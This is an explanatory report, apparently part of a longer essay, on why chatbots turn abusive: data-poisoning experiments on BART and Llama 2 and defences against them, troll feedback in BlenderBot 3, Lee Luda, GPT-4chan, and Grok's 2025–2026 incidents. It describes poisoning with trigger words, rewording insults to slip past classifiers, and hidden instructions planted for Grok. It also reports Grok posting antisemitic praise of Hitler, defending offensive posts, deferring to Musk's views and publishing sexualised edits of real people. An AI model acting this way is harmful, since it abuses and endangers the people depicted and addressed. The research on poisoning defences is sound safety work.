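An operator can also find and remove abuse in the stored conversations before training. Weeks and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over the data at the 30% injection rate and deleted whatever it flagged. The share of BART's replies that were toxic fell from 21.98% to zero for clean messages and from 60.52% to 5.86% for toxic ones. A second check, on the chatbot's finished replies, lowered the last figure only slightly, to 5.42%.

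The filter worked even better against the trigger word, where the rate for BART fell from 89.62% to 0.02%. That attack requires training data that pairs the word with an insult many times, so removing most of the insults keeps the model from learning to link the two. General abuse is harder to clean up because each insult that gets through still has some effect on the model.

These results overstate how well the filter works, since the team had trained it on abuse similar to the troll's. A well-prepared troll can reword insults until a comparable classifier no longer flags them. When the team's troll did this, BART gave toxic replies to 36.72% of toxic messages with the training filter, and to 18.24% with both checks. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, caught only 17.3% of the abuse at its recommended setting, so the team had to make it much stricter.

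Several of the same researchers later tested Llama 2, a newer model, in a version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Optimus* (2026, first posted in 2025), Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the examples had offensive replies. The toxic share of its replies to toxic messages rose from 8.8% to 50.8%, while BlenderBot's rose from 4.6% to 14.2%. Llama 2's safety training did not prevent it from learning to give toxic replies. Its replies to non-toxic messages stayed almost entirely clean, so testing with only non-toxic messages would again have missed the problem.

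The team also poisoned the data with subtler replies that agreed with a user's hateful remark, expressed a prejudice, or ignored a sign that the user might be thinking of self-harm. Such replies may contain no rude words. When they made up only 10% of the data, Llama 2's rate rose from 13.1% to 59.6%. Deleting the data that the best available filter flagged lowered the rate to 44.1%, and using OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it only to 53%.

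Optimus, the team's own defence, keeps a flagged example but replaces its toxic reply with a polite one. A further round of training, called direct preference optimisation, then uses both replies to make the model more likely to give the polite one and less likely to give the toxic one. It also limits how far the model can drift from its earlier version, which helps to keep the conversation fluent. With a stock polite reply, Llama 2's rate fell to 0.2% for offensive material and 3% for the subtler kind, both lower than before the poisoning. Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the 2023 attack with reworded insults on BART. The rate for toxic messages was 18.08% with the two filters together and 0.64% with Optimus.

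Comparing pairs matters because the model can learn a general preference from the examples the classifier catches. According to the abstract, Optimus can cope even when the classifier misses 85% of one kind of toxic reply. The results support this for prejudice and ignored risks. But when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agreed with a hateful remark, the retrained chatbot's toxicity rate was still 46%. Agreeing with hateful remarks is a serious weakness in a chatbot that answers in hostile threads.

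Cheruvu and colleagues compared Optimus with StarDSS, a rival defence that scores each reply piece by piece during training and suppresses the unsafe pieces. StarDSS left a rate of 54.3% on the subtler material and badly damaged the model's fluency. It may do better elsewhere, because the comparison used the Optimus team's own test material and one of the StarDSS training runs failed. The effect on the much stronger models of late 2026 could be larger or smaller than on Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

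### BlenderBot 3 and the search for helpful users

On 5 August 2022, Meta tried the retraining loop with real people by putting BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, on a web page open to adults in the United States. Each person talked to it privately, so its replies were not public posts. Meta required users to agree not to provoke it into offensive statements on purpose (Meta AI, 2022).

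Three days later, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had already shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as a way to build better chatbots. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by then.

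Retraining on what the public said almost certainly had nothing to do with BlenderBot 3's abusive replies, unlike in the usual story about Tay. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would retrain the model in large batches, not during conversations. The original training text included a great deal of Reddit discussion, and the chatbot could also pick up material from search results or the user's own messages. Chatbots like this can be abusive before any retraining on users. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent posts from 4chan's politics board to a small, early BlenderBot that had not been retrained on its users. It gave toxic replies to about 8% of them, and in more than half of those cases the post itself was not toxic.

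Meta then used the conversations to study the effects of retraining. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of users were hostile, either sending toxic messages or trying to trip up the chatbot. In samples from both sides, paid raters found 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's.

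Training the chatbot to write like these users therefore made it worse. The team scored each version by the percentage of its replies that a quality classifier rated as good. Adding all the users' messages to the training data lowered the score from 83.3% to 79%, while adding all the chatbot's own messages raised it slightly, to 84.2%. The score improved much more when the team used the classifier to sort the chatbot's old replies into good and bad, then trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. This raised the score to 90.4%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%.

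The same classifier selected the training examples and scored the results, so some improvement was to be expected. But human raters also preferred the full-sized retrained model, rating 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

Selective training improved the chatbot's conversation but not its safety under attack. In the most hostile test conversations, a small version of the original model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time, and this fell to 59.8% after the first round of selective training. The team had to teach safety separately, by taking contexts in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and training it to change the subject instead. When they used a single stock sentence for this, the chatbot began changing the subject in harmless conversations too, and its quality score dropped to 39.7%. Varying the sentence and training the model not to use it in harmless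 conversations produced safe replies 99.6% of the time and restored the quality score to 90.4%.

The classifier learned what a good reply was partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This gives trolls another way to influence the training, because they can give abusive replies a thumbs up without writing any abuse themselves. But Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback looked genuine even in hostile conversations. Many people who insulted the chatbot still rated its replies honestly, perhaps because they didn't know the ratings would make a difference.

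In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a toxicity classifier, not a chatbot, on messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier made errors on 4% of test messages when trained with helpers alone, and on 31% when trolls were included.

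To find the bad labels, the team set aside part of the data, trained a classifier on the rest, and had it predict the labels it had not seen. The team treated any label that disagreed with the prediction as suspicious. Removing suspicious labels one at a time lowered the error to 19%. But trolls tend to troll repeatedly, so the team also counted the disagreements for each user and removed everyone with too many. Removing the worst users and then the remaining suspicious labels lowered the error to 12%. Knowing exactly who was lying would have lowered it to 8%.

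A gentler version gives each message a score that mixes the two kinds of evidence:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the same user's other messages)

The operator chooses α, which lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a doubtful message with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 when the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.4 when they average 0.2. The operator can keep the first user's message and drop the second's, although the two look equally good on their own. This would make it easy to catch the twenty trolls in the earlier example, who each left 20 messages, but if 400 accounts had left one message each, there would be no other messages to average.

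No defence reduced the classifier's error when trolls wrote only subtle abuse, without swear words, and always labelled it safe. Ordinary training gave an error of 21%, and removing whole users raised it to 38%. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the classifier had nothing to check the trolls' labels against and sometimes removed helpful users. Ju and colleagues point out that stored conversations without any ratings resemble this case, because nobody has marked the abuse as abuse. They found that judging users as well as messages helped on a sample of real BlenderBot 3 conversations, but the sample had only 527 messages.

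### Two chatbots that were abusive from the start

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Its maker, Scatter Lab, suspended it in January 2021. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes complaints that Luda used racist, homophobic and ableist language. Luda made these remarks in private chats and users passed them on, so the chatbot did not post them publicly itself.

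The evidence suggests that Luda's problems came from the material Scatter Lab built it from, although people often mention it alongside Tay as if its users had corrupted it. The company ran apps, including Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships from their conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. The Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* quotes a figure of about 10 billion items of conversation between real couples. The privacy regulator, which later penalised the company, put it at 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

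The best clue to where Luda's replies came from is the personal data in them. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that they included the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the apps. Trolls on Messenger are unlikely to have known these details, so at least some of the replies came straight from the old chats. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Luda's database held about 100 million messages. If Luda chose its replies from those messages, it could have repeated a couple's prejudices word for word, as it did with account numbers.

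Users provoked Luda, and their messages may have drawn out some of its worst answers. It is unclear whether Scatter Lab also retrained Luda on those messages, but the older private chats it was built from are enough to explain the abuse. Filtering new conversations would not have removed the abuse and personal details already in those chats. Scatter Lab would have had to remove them before launch or not use the chats at all.

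GPT-4chan's abuse clearly came from the data used to fine-tune it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an existing language model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, whose users had targeted Tay six years earlier. He then set the model to post on the same board without disclosing that the posts were automated. It made thousands of posts, many as hateful as those it was trained on.

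GPT-4chan was fully a posting chatbot, and its harm came from its original training data. The board's users had written that text long before the chatbot existed, with no intention of influencing it. Kilcher had chosen the data for what it contained, and nobody had poisoned it. People who argued with the chatbot on the board could affect its next reply through the thread, but they did not retrain it. The early BlenderBot that Si and colleagues tested read posts from the same board as context and mostly answered them without abuse, whereas GPT-4chan was trained on the board's posts and wrote similar ones.

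The board also gained thousands of machine-written posts. Anyone who later collects the board's text to train a model will collect those posts too, unless they can identify them.

### What operators say about using people's posts

Operators disclose that they train on users' conversations. Weeks and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by OpenAI that it uses conversations with ChatGPT to improve its models, and they note that Replika, a companion app, also trains on its users' chats. Those chats are private. For a chatbot that posts in public, the clearest statement is still X's permission for xAI to train on exchanges with Grok and on public posts.

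That permission covers several different practices. If xAI trained Grok to imitate the people who write to it, the Virginia Tech experiments suggest what could go wrong. This is unlikely to be the main use, because people mostly ask Grok questions and a company doesn't want its chatbot to answer with more questions. If xAI instead used people's reactions to decide which of Grok's replies were good, trolls could reward the bad ones, as in the experiment with helpers and trolls. If it trained on public posts in general, the data could include Grok's own replies, which are also public posts. X's statement does not specify which of these xAI does, or how it screens the material first.

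Meta was far more open about BlenderBot 3. It asked users for permission to share their conversations, described how it selected the training examples, and released more than 353,000 conversations, with identifying details removed, for other researchers to check. But BlenderBot 3 was a research project, and a company with competitors has reasons to keep such details private.

Opting out of Grok's training protects a user's privacy, but it may make the remaining data worse. People who worry about how a company uses their words may opt out, while those who hope to teach Grok an insult have every reason to stay in. Musk's request for "politically incorrect" facts had a similar drawback, because the people who replied were the ones who most wanted to influence Grok.

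## Grok on X: the operator's instructions and the tone of the thread

A chatbot can turn abusive from one reply to the next without being retrained. Grok's answers changed suddenly three times in the first seven months of 2025, and each time xAI blamed a few sentences in the system prompt.

### How a few sentences can change a reply

A language model's next word depends on the whole context, so the same model can be polite under one system prompt and crude under another. The system prompt describes the kind of reply the operator wants, while the posts above the question act as examples of how people in that thread write. If the last four posts are insults, a fifth is a likely continuation, because quarrels in the model's training text usually continued. Developers train models to stay polite in these cases, but this only makes an abusive reply less likely.

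The prompt and the thread can combine, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the odds of an abusive reply are 1 to 1,000 in a friendly thread, and each abusive post above the question multiplies them by 5. Three such posts raise the odds to 125 to 1,000, or about one reply in nine. Now suppose the operator adds an instruction to match the tone of the thread, and each abusive post multiplies the odds by 10 instead. Three posts then raise the odds to 1 to 1, or one reply in two. A friendly thread has no abusive posts, so an operator who tested the instruction only there would notice no difference.

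The words a model has already written in a reply also become part of its context, so an insult in the first sentence makes another more likely in the second. Once a model has begun to write like an extremist, it predicts what an extremist would write next. The blogger thezvi suggests in *No, Grok, No* that this made Grok's posts of July 2025 worse.

### Two prompt changes in early 2025

In February 2025, shortly before @grok began answering in threads, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. When they asked to see its reasoning, they found an instruction to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Readers who saw only the answer couldn't tell that a name was missing from it.

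Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who blamed an employee, said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Nolan also quotes him as saying the system was "working as it should", since users had spotted the line and xAI had removed it at once. But a single employee had been able to change Grok's answers for everyone, and xAI learned of it from the public. When Fortune asked Grok the question, it replied that Musk did amplify disinformation. Removing the line was enough to restore the old answer because the model still had what it had learned about Musk.

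The change in May was more obvious. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and Grok replied that the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa was "highly debated", without mentioning baseball. According to Czopek, xAI said that the unauthorised edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That instruction was in Grok's context even when people asked about baseball, and it evidently didn't make clear when Grok should follow it.

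In the same reply, Grok also wrote that South African courts had called the idea of a genocide "imagined". It would have been less likely to add this if xAI had retrained it to treat the genocide as real. The reply looks more like the output of a model following an instruction to raise the subject and otherwise relying on its existing training. That month Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, which an instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously explain.

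Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that someone made the May change at 3:15 am Pacific time, which led many people to suspect Musk. The hour is weak evidence, since anybody with access could have been awake. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review, but neither measure prevented what happened in July.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

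Musk had been unhappy with Grok's answers for some time. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his June plan to have a newer Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain on the result. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company changed the published system prompt to tell Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

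*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users soon complained of a political slant. In one exchange that thezvi reproduces, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In another, a user asked whether a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok answered yes, named Jewish executives, and offered theories about their motives.

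At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software behind @grok. The update brought back "deprecated" instructions, which were still in the code but were no longer supposed to be used. It stayed live for 16 hours. At the rate researchers measured in August, Grok would have posted about 200,000 replies in that time, but nobody has published a count of the abusive ones.

The best-known replies began with an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". thezvi quotes a commentator who concluded from the account's stolen and AI-made photos that it was a troll. Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and commented on her surname with the antisemitic meme "Every damn time". When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Another user asked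 which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler, who would "spot the pattern" and act "decisively, every damn time". Asked why Hitler would be effective, it again cited a "pattern" and recommended camps.

These phrases recurred, as expected when a model continues from its own earlier posts. The news reports don't always show which replies shared a thread, so some users may have quoted the earlier ones.

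Grok also used the name "MechaHitler", which comes from the video game Wolfenstein 3D. thezvi calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler, since a user seems to have pushed it to choose between two offensive names, but adds that any other model would have avoided the trap. Some of Grok's offensive posts had nothing to do with Jews. Will Stancil, a political commentator, complained that Grok was publishing violent rape fantasies about members of the public. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) mentions offensive replies about Polish politicians and an insult to Turkey's president.

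Around 3 pm Pacific time, Grok's account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". xAI then stopped Grok's written replies, and for a while the chatbot could reply only with pictures.

### The three instructions that xAI blamed

xAI published its explanation from Grok's account late on Friday 11 July. Maginative judged that a person had written it, which is worth knowing because the model writes nearly everything else that appears there. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company found the cause through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. An engineer can give the model the same thread many times, leave out a different line of the prompt each time, and note when the abuse stops.

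Removing one line at a time from the instructions can give misleading results, because if either of two lines is enough to cause the abuse, removing only one changes nothing. xAI mentioned other experiments, so it may have tested combinations. Because it published no figures, outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

In its statement, which Willison reproduces, xAI identified three lines in its instructions to Grok. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. xAI said this line made Grok prioritise earlier posts in the thread, even unsavoury ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

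Another instruction was for Grok to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information from the original post. According to xAI, Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" to be engaging, and gave unethical or controversial opinions. The ban on repetition may have made matters worse, although xAI did not say so, because a chatbot that has to match the tone of a thread full of insults without repeating anything has to write new insults.

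The remaining line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI listed it among the instructions responsible but did not describe its specific effect. It probably encouraged Grok to join in with racist jokes, since people who decline to do so are often called politically correct.

### Was it the users, the prompt or the model?

Musk first said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, and Musk meant that this one had let people manipulate Grok.

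Musk's account fits the question about historical figures fairly well, because the user who asked it plainly wanted a particular answer. It doesn't fit the remark about Steinberg's surname, which Grok made when asked to identify somebody. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references unprompted. xAI's account covers more of these cases, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a thread can spoil the answer to an innocent question.

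A screenshot can make a reply look less provoked than it was. As thezvi points out, users can hide invisible instructions in messages to Grok, and these can turn up in unexpected places. That week, a user called Pliny planted a joke instruction about his follower count. Grok later tagged him, apparently unprompted, in a reply that included an encoded image and referred to the joke.

Many critics blamed Grok's behavior on the published instruction about politically incorrect claims. thezvi, writing on 9 July, doubted that such a line could have caused it alone, and was very confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no comparable effect. The post also quotes a user who had noticed a larger change two days earlier, when xAI removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. thezvi's best guess was that xAI had fine-tuned the model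 and that the prompt changes had contributed.

The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts thought Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok with human feedback, changing its system prompt, or both, to make it more right-wing. Fine-tuning a model for one trait can also change others, because the model stores related ideas together. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also made it express extreme views on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In principle, training Grok to be less "woke" could have had a similar side effect.

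Grok's private chat apparently kept working normally while the public account was praising Hitler. If xAI had fine-tuned a model that both of them used, the private version should have changed too. This isn't conclusive, because the two may have run on different versions, but together with the sudden start of the posts it favours xAI's explanation. Engadget argues similarly that the original training data can't easily explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update.

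On 12 July Musk blamed the model. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the one a developer trains first, on the largest body of text, before any fine-tuning. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the statement xAI had just published, which, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes, blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. Musk had also complained of "far too much garbage" in foundation models in June, when he objected to Grok quoting the mainstream media, so he was probably repeating an old opinion rather than reporting the investigation's findings.

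The instructions explain why the abuse started that night, but Grok's training helps to explain why three fairly ordinary sentences were enough to start it. None of them mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler. The "every damn time" meme came either from Grok's training or from posts in its context, and Grok needed its training to interpret it. Given the same instructions and threads, a model with different training might have refused to join in, as thezvi expected Grok's competitors to do. Removing the three sentences stopped the abuse but did not make Grok any more resistant to the next badly chosen instruction.

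The revised prompt still encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", so xAI evidently did not think that line was the cause. The prompt also told Grok to assume that media and X users were biased, and not to engage directly with people who seemed to be trying to manipulate it.

The episode also exposed a gap in the promise xAI had made in May. People who read the published prompt focused on the line about political incorrectness, but the lines xAI later blamed came in through an update to other code. A published prompt is useful to outsiders only if it contains everything the operator gives the model. Reviewing edits to the prompt also doesn't help much if a software update can restore old instructions without anyone editing the prompt.

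### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on the day after the Hitler posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked about the Middle East, immigration or abortion, its displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's own posts on the subject.

xAI's explanation was that no one had told it to. A user would ask "What do you think?", and the model would reason that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to give an answer in line with the company's. Its search for a surname, which turned up "MechaHitler", went wrong in much the same way. In both cases the question assumed that Grok had something it lacked, and the search results filled the gap.

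This explanation is plausible, because models learn who made them and a company's chatbot usually speaks for the company. It is also convenient for xAI, which had been trying to bring Grok's politics closer to Musk's. Outsiders could read the system prompt but not the training data, so they could not rule out that training had taught the model to defer to Musk without an explicit instruction.

xAI responded by adding another sentence to the prompt. Willison found the new line, which begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and rules out relying on Grok's own past statements. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also reports the change. The change was quick to make, but it only told the model not to act on its tendency to look for an authority and did not remove that tendency. xAI said it intended to correct the behaviour in the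 model itself later.

### Abuse on request in March 2026

In early March 2026, X users found that Grok would write extremely offensive posts if they asked for something "vulgar" and told it not to hold back. JOE's *Liverpool launch complaint over despicable post made by X AI bot Grok* (2026) quotes a request for a vulgar post about Liverpool football club and its fans that added "don't forget about Hillsborough and heysel". Grok blamed Liverpool's supporters for the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough stadium, which killed 97 of them.

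The accusation is false. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* explains that police at first blamed the fans, but new inquests found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The user had not supplied the accusation. People had repeated the police version for decades, so it probably appeared many times in Grok's training text, and a request to offend Liverpool fans made Grok likely to repeat it.

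An account with Celtic branding got Grok to blame Rangers, the other big Glasgow club, for the 1971 disaster at Rangers' own stadium. Other users asked for posts about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed eight Manchester United players, and about the recent death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* describes streams of replies that abused Islam and Hinduism in racist terms.

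Musk's phrase "too compliant to user prompts" fits these posts much better than those of July 2025. Users openly asked for abuse, naming a target and a style, and Grok wrote it. Removing the tone instruction from the prompt the previous summer could not have prevented this, because users were now supplying an instruction of their own. Grok composed these posts itself, whereas in August 2026 it apparently just copied what a user had written when it published the accusation against Musk that IBTimes UK reported.

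Grok's replies defended the posts. In one that GOAL quotes, it wrote that it followed prompts "without added censorship". In another, it argued that the Hillsborough post was not hate speech under British law because football fans are not a protected group. That argument doesn't cover the posts about Islam and Hinduism, since the same reply listed religion among the protected characteristics.

xAI had also treated offensiveness as a selling point. In early 2025 its FAQ page described an "Unhinged Mode" whose responses were meant to be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", according to Nolan. On X, unlike in a private chat, the bereaved can read such a response too. A company that wants to offer both has to make the model, or a filter after it, treat the same request differently in the two places.

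Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reported that X removed the posts about Liverpool and Manchester United that Sunday, after both clubs complained. Sky Sports noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were going unanswered and suggested that xAI might have blocked certain wording. If so, users could get around the block with a synonym. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) quotes an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, who acknowledged "some unacceptable responses" and said that engineers were investigating. Unlike the account given in July 2025, his did not name an instruction or give a cause.

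### How often Grok was abusive, and what set it off

The incidents that reach the news are a tiny part of what Grok posts. Migliarini and colleagues looked for abuse more systematically in the @GrokSet data. The toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. It marked 150 as obscene, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit, and put the other 117 in a general category. Three people then reviewed every flagged reply to see what had led up to it.

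They found that Grok was rarely toxic without provocation, and that most cases followed one of two patterns. In one, persona adoption, a user asks Grok to play a character. For example, after somebody posted condolences to Nepal over deadly floods, another user asked for an English translation with curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok supplied it. In the "vulgar" requests of March 2026, users similarly presented abuse as a matter of style.

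In the other pattern, Grok mirrors the user's tone. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok correctly explained what heat does to the proteins in muscle, but swore throughout, although nobody had asked it to. Migliarini and colleagues don't give a count for each pattern, so it is unclear which was more common.

Neither pattern always holds. When a user called Grok an "unsouled machine" and asked how a cartoon queen would handle "jewish subversion", Grok discussed the cartoon and rejected the antisemitic premise. It usually responded to trolling with a mild joke and changed the subject. Safety training evidently prevented abuse in most hostile exchanges, as one would expect if a hostile thread makes abuse more likely but not certain.

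The figure of 0.09% is a lower bound, mainly because X had probably deleted many of the worst replies before the researchers collected their data. Futurism describes staff hurrying in July to delete posts that praised Hitler. If X removed the most shocking replies, and some of those were unprovoked, the surviving posts also overstate how much Grok's abuse depended on provocation by users.

July is also underrepresented. The researchers' software collected up to 300 conversations per six-hour block in most months, but they reduced this to about 150 in July and the first week of August while they tested changes to the software. July therefore has about half the weight of a normal month in the total, although the smaller sample doesn't by itself lower July's own rate. If Grok was at its worst in July, the overall rate is too low.

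At 150 conversations per block, the 16 hours of the July failure would contribute about 400 conversations, or roughly 900 replies by Grok at the collection's average. If Grok posted 200,000 replies in that time and 100 of them were openly antisemitic, the sample would contain fewer than one of those 100 on average, even if X had deleted nothing.

The classifier could miss such a reply even when it was in the sample. Detoxify first gave each reply a general toxicity score, and the software looked for a specific category only if the score exceeded 0.9. It then assigned the first category that fitted, checking for attacks on a group's identity last, after obscenity and insults. An obscene antisemitic insult would therefore count as obscene. A reply that calmly recommends Hitler for dealing with a "pattern" contains no swear words and might not have reached 0.9. Grok may have written some of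 its insults to Polish politicians in Polish, which was not among the seven languages the classifier covered.

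## Sexualised images made in public replies

In late December 2025, Grok began granting many more public requests to alter photographs of real people. A user would tag @grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to show the person in less clothing, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

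### One request instead of four steps

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps. An abuser had to find a tool, such as a "nudifier" website, then get a photo of the person and upload it. The tool made the image in private. To humiliate the person publicly, the abuser then had to post it, and had time to reconsider before doing so.

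On X, a single public request was enough to have a sexualised image made and published. Grok was built into the platform, the original photo was usually already on X, and Grok posted the edited image in a public reply. Nobody, including the user who had asked for the image, saw it before Grok posted it.

Most posts that tagged Grok were replies to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. Of the 50,000, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day, among the notifications of likes on the photo, she saw that users were asking Grok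 to undress her.

Grok could already make sexual pictures. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025, and that the states suing in November 2026 say xAI built it to produce nudity. Grok had also posted sexualised edits on X before, but Digital Camera World reports that it began refusing similar requests after a news report about them.

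At the end of December, X added an "edit image" option to the menu on every photo. Ynetnews' *Grok can put a bikini on anything* pointed out that the option neither required the consent of the person pictured nor notified them. Around the same time, according to Fortune (2026), the @grok account "apparently began granting" many of the requests people made in threads. It isn't clear whether xAI had removed a safeguard or switched to an image model that lacked one.

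### How the practice spread

The Quint describes a user who, on 27 December, went from post to post asking Grok to reduce the clothing in pictures of women and female characters. By 30 December, Grok had received hundreds of such requests, involving politicians, models and ordinary people. The trend began with users asking for celebrities in bikinis as a joke, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026).

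Musk joined in by asking Grok to put him in a bikini, and replied "Perfect". On 31 December he shared a bikini picture and another joke image. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, about fourteen times as many.

Musk's posts probably contributed to the increase, but it is hard to say how much. According to Holyrood, the editing feature launched on 29 December, so most of the earlier nine days came before it. Requests may also have been rising already. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the total from 29 December to 8 January at about 4.6 million images. If that total is comparable with the newspaper's, Grok made roughly 100,000 to 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which would be a large part of the 311,762.

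The company was slow to treat this as a fault in its product. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk first laughed at the pictures and praised the growth in X's users. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

X's first official response, on 3 January, warned users that X removed illegal content and that people who prompted Grok to make such content could lose their accounts. Musk wrote that these people would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The response announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) objected that users had not needed to trick the system, because simple requests worked.

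### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and found that 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre then applied that percentage to all 4.6 million images.

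With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image affects the total far more. The centre counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, regardless of who had requested them, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. The 3 million is not a count of victims, because it includes jokes and pictures that people requested of themselves.

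The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because there were so few cases, the estimate is less certain, with a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000 before allowing for any mistakes about people's ages. Bouchaud found a lower rate in a different collection of 20,000 images, most of them from before the peak. A manual check confirmed that 30 images in that collection showed very young women or girls in minimal clothing.

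The New York Times reporters used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Counted by | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
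| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
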